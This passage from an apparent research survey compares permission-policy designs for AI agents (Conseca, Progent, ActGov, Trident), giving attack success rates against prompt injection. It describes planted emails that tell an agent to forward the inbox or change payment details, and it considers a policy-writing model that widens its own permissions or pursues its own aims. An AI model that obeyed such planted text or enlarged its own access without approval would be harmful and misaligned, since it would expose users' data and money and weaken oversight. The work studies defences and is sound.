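Neither fixed policy did both jobs, which supports the premise that people can't write one policy to suit every task. The test was small, with a single planted email, and Tsai and Bagdasarian call the results preliminary. They also assume that the agent means well, though it may make mistakes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that the design assumes the policy-writing model is safe, which undermines its guarantees. In the thought cases, Conseca would enforce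 a misreading or a convenient extra permission exactly as written unless someone read the policy first, and user approval is optional.

### Updating permissions during the task

People writing a policy in advance can't anticipate what requests will arrive by email. Christodorescu and colleagues describe it as an open problem to change an agent's permissions safely while its context contains untrusted text. They suggest policy languages that let a program work out how each change affects the agent's overall privilege.

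*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system. A model writes an initial policy from the request and proposes changes as results come in. An SMT solver compares each proposal with the current policy. If the proposal allows nothing that the current policy doesn't, it takes effect immediately; otherwise, somebody has to approve it.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding those tools, which requires approval. After the agent looks up the right Slack account, the model narrows the policy to allow Slack messages only to that account, and this change takes effect automatically. Later, an email contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox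 to a stranger. If the instruction misleads the model into proposing permission to send email, the solver marks the proposal as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 2.5%, which is good evidence that a model can often tell from a request which tools a task needs. With policy updates, the share fell to 1.0%, even though the researchers had the system approve every expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to consider.

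The solver guarantees that permissions don't grow without approval, but this doesn't cover the initial policy, which has no earlier policy to be compared with. If the model misreads the request or includes an unnecessary permission at the start, that error becomes part of the baseline for every later comparison. An organization can add fixed policies that the model can't override, which would limit what the initial policy could permit. Narrowing can also go wrong. If the lookup returned the wrong Slack account, the policy would narrow to that account, and the solver would correctly report that permissions had shrunk.

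### Proposing rules for a solver and an administrator

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has a model propose rules before the agent goes into service. The model works from tool descriptions, records of harmless tasks and records of attacks that succeeded. A solver then looks for situations that the rules allow but a preset safety requirement forbids. If it finds any, the rules go back for revision. Once none are left, administrators confirm the rules and the system freezes them, so nothing the agent reads later can change them.

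Zhang and colleagues report that ActGov made prompt injection succeed less often on two sets of tests, preserved the agents' ability to finish tasks and outperformed existing defences. Its proofs cover only the preset requirements, so they would miss a misread refund limit unless one of those requirements mentioned refunds. While the agent is running, a language model also still supplies some of the facts that the rules test, such as whether part of a tool call came from untrusted text. If the model gets such a fact wrong, a correct rule can give the wrong answer.

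### Choosing from templates

In *Trident*, permissions can change during a task, but the policy-writing model can't change them on its own. An administrator writes a library of templates and a root policy that sets the outer limit for every task. When a task starts, a model that sees only trusted inputs writes a ceiling and an initial policy for that task, and a solver confirms that both fit within the root policy. For permissions whose details will emerge later, the model can select a template and make it stricter, but can't write a new one or loosen an existing one.

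Suppose a user asks the agent to deal with a caterer's email and pay from the team account. The administrator's template allows one payment of up to $5,000 to a supplier on file. If the user's request mentions a maximum of $2,500, the model can lower the cap to that amount. The account number comes from the supplier's record, so an email with new bank details can't change where the money goes. If the agent needs to do something that no rule covers, the system asks the user to approve that one action. If the action is outside the root policy, the system refuses it without asking the user.

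The paper tests this on 45 new tasks, most of which require the agent to get part of its plan from the email or file that contains the attack. Under attack, the agent completed 54% to 74% of tasks, depending on the model, and did better than Progent with all four models. No attack succeeded when a user reviewed the requests and was assumed to reject every one that showed the attacker's action, but the testers in Anthropic's study rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. When every request was granted, 3.4% to 4.8% of attacks succeeded, which is probably closer to what a typical user would get.

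Progent, whose model reads tool results when it proposes policy changes, did poorly on the same tests. With every change approved, between 7.0% and 41.8% of attacks succeeded. Between 5.8% and 11.9% succeeded without any approval request that showed the attacker's action, so even a perfect reviewer of those requests would have missed them. *Trident* designed the tests around the kind of task it handles, so they suit it. It also costs 3.8 times as much as Progent per task with GPT-4.1.

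Generic root policies gave most of the benefit of the handwritten ones, which complicates the claim that better policies are worth much effort. The generic policies allowed all reading and required a task rule or an approval for every change. Under attack, the GPT-4.1 agent completed 52.5% of tasks with them, compared with 54.2% with the handwritten policies. With every approval request granted, 5.8% of attacks succeeded, up from 4.1%. The handwritten policy matters more for a user who approves too readily, because no approval can go beyond it.

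The designs differ most in when the model writes and whether it can add to its own permissions:

| Design | When the model writes | Can it add permissions without anyone's approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's suggestions | When the user runs the command | No, the user has to ask for them |
| Conseca | Before each task | Yes, unless the developer asks users to approve each policy |
| Progent | Before and during each task | In the initial policy, yes. Afterwards, only if the owner automates approval |
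| ActGov | Before the agent goes into service | No |
| *Trident* | Before each task, and when the user requests a change | Before the task, within the root policy. Afterwards, no |

The published results for Conseca, Progent, ActGov and *Trident* all concern attacks by outsiders. In the main experiments on Progent and *Trident*, the same model wrote the policy and acted under it, but the researchers did not measure how often it made the same misreading in both roles. They also did not test a policy-writing model that prefers convenience or has aims of its own. For those cases, the argument depends on how the systems are designed. *Trident*'s limits hold whatever its models do, which the paper supports with computer-checked proofs about a formal model of the system.

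### Which jobs the arguments permit

Helping to write a policy can mean at least six different jobs, and the arguments don't treat them alike:

| Job | Should the model that will act under the policy do it? |
|---|---|
| Flagging ambiguity | Yes |
| Testing | Yes, alongside tests from someone else |
| Drafting | Yes, if someone checks the draft against a statement the model didn't write |
| Narrowing | Usually, with a quick way to undo it |
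| Widening | It may ask, and someone else decides |
| Approving | No |

Letting a model flag ambiguity in a rule carries little risk. Flagging that a $200 limit could apply per item or per order doesn't change the policy, and if the model is honest, it may prevent a misreading. But the company shouldn't treat the absence of flags as proof that the rule is clear.

The model can usefully invent a hundred unusual refunds to test the policy. But if it also decides which of them the policy should allow, the tests can't expose a misreading of the rules. A manager could judge a sample of the refunds without seeing the draft policy.

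A model can draft the policy that binds it without violating separation of duties, as long as the draft does not take effect on its own. In all three hypothetical cases, the protection comes from a check that someone else controls, so a company without such a check has little reason to trust a policy the model wrote for itself more than it trusts the model. The model should also finish the draft before it reads anything from outsiders.

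Narrowing is safe enough to automate for most permissions. The exceptions are those the agent rarely needs but that are critical when it does, such as permission to stop shipments of a recalled product. A model that judges from the current task has no basis for keeping them, so the company can mark them as permissions the model may not remove.

The evidence is least favourable to a model's involvement when the change would widen the agent's access. Agents tend to request more access after something has failed, which is when the models that Yang and colleagues tested judged worst, or after reading text that an outsider may have written. Parkinson and colleagues would let an agent borrow permissions within its owner's bounds, but they treat the part of the agent that plans its actions as a possible adversary. If an agent keeps asking for the same access, the owner considers whether to make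 that access permanent.

Someone other than the model that helped write the policy has to approve it. A second copy of the same model doesn't qualify, since it is likely to repeat the first one's misreading. A different model can screen drafts and reject bad ones, but letting it give final approval would make sense only for changes that the company could easily reverse.

The practical objection is that people can't keep up with an agent that may need new permissions many times a day. An owner who receives every request will soon approve them all. With templates and preset bounds, people can make the decision in advance, when they are less busy. A manager who has once approved "one payment of up to $5,000 to a supplier on file" doesn't have to judge each invoice, and the model can use that permission without having written it.
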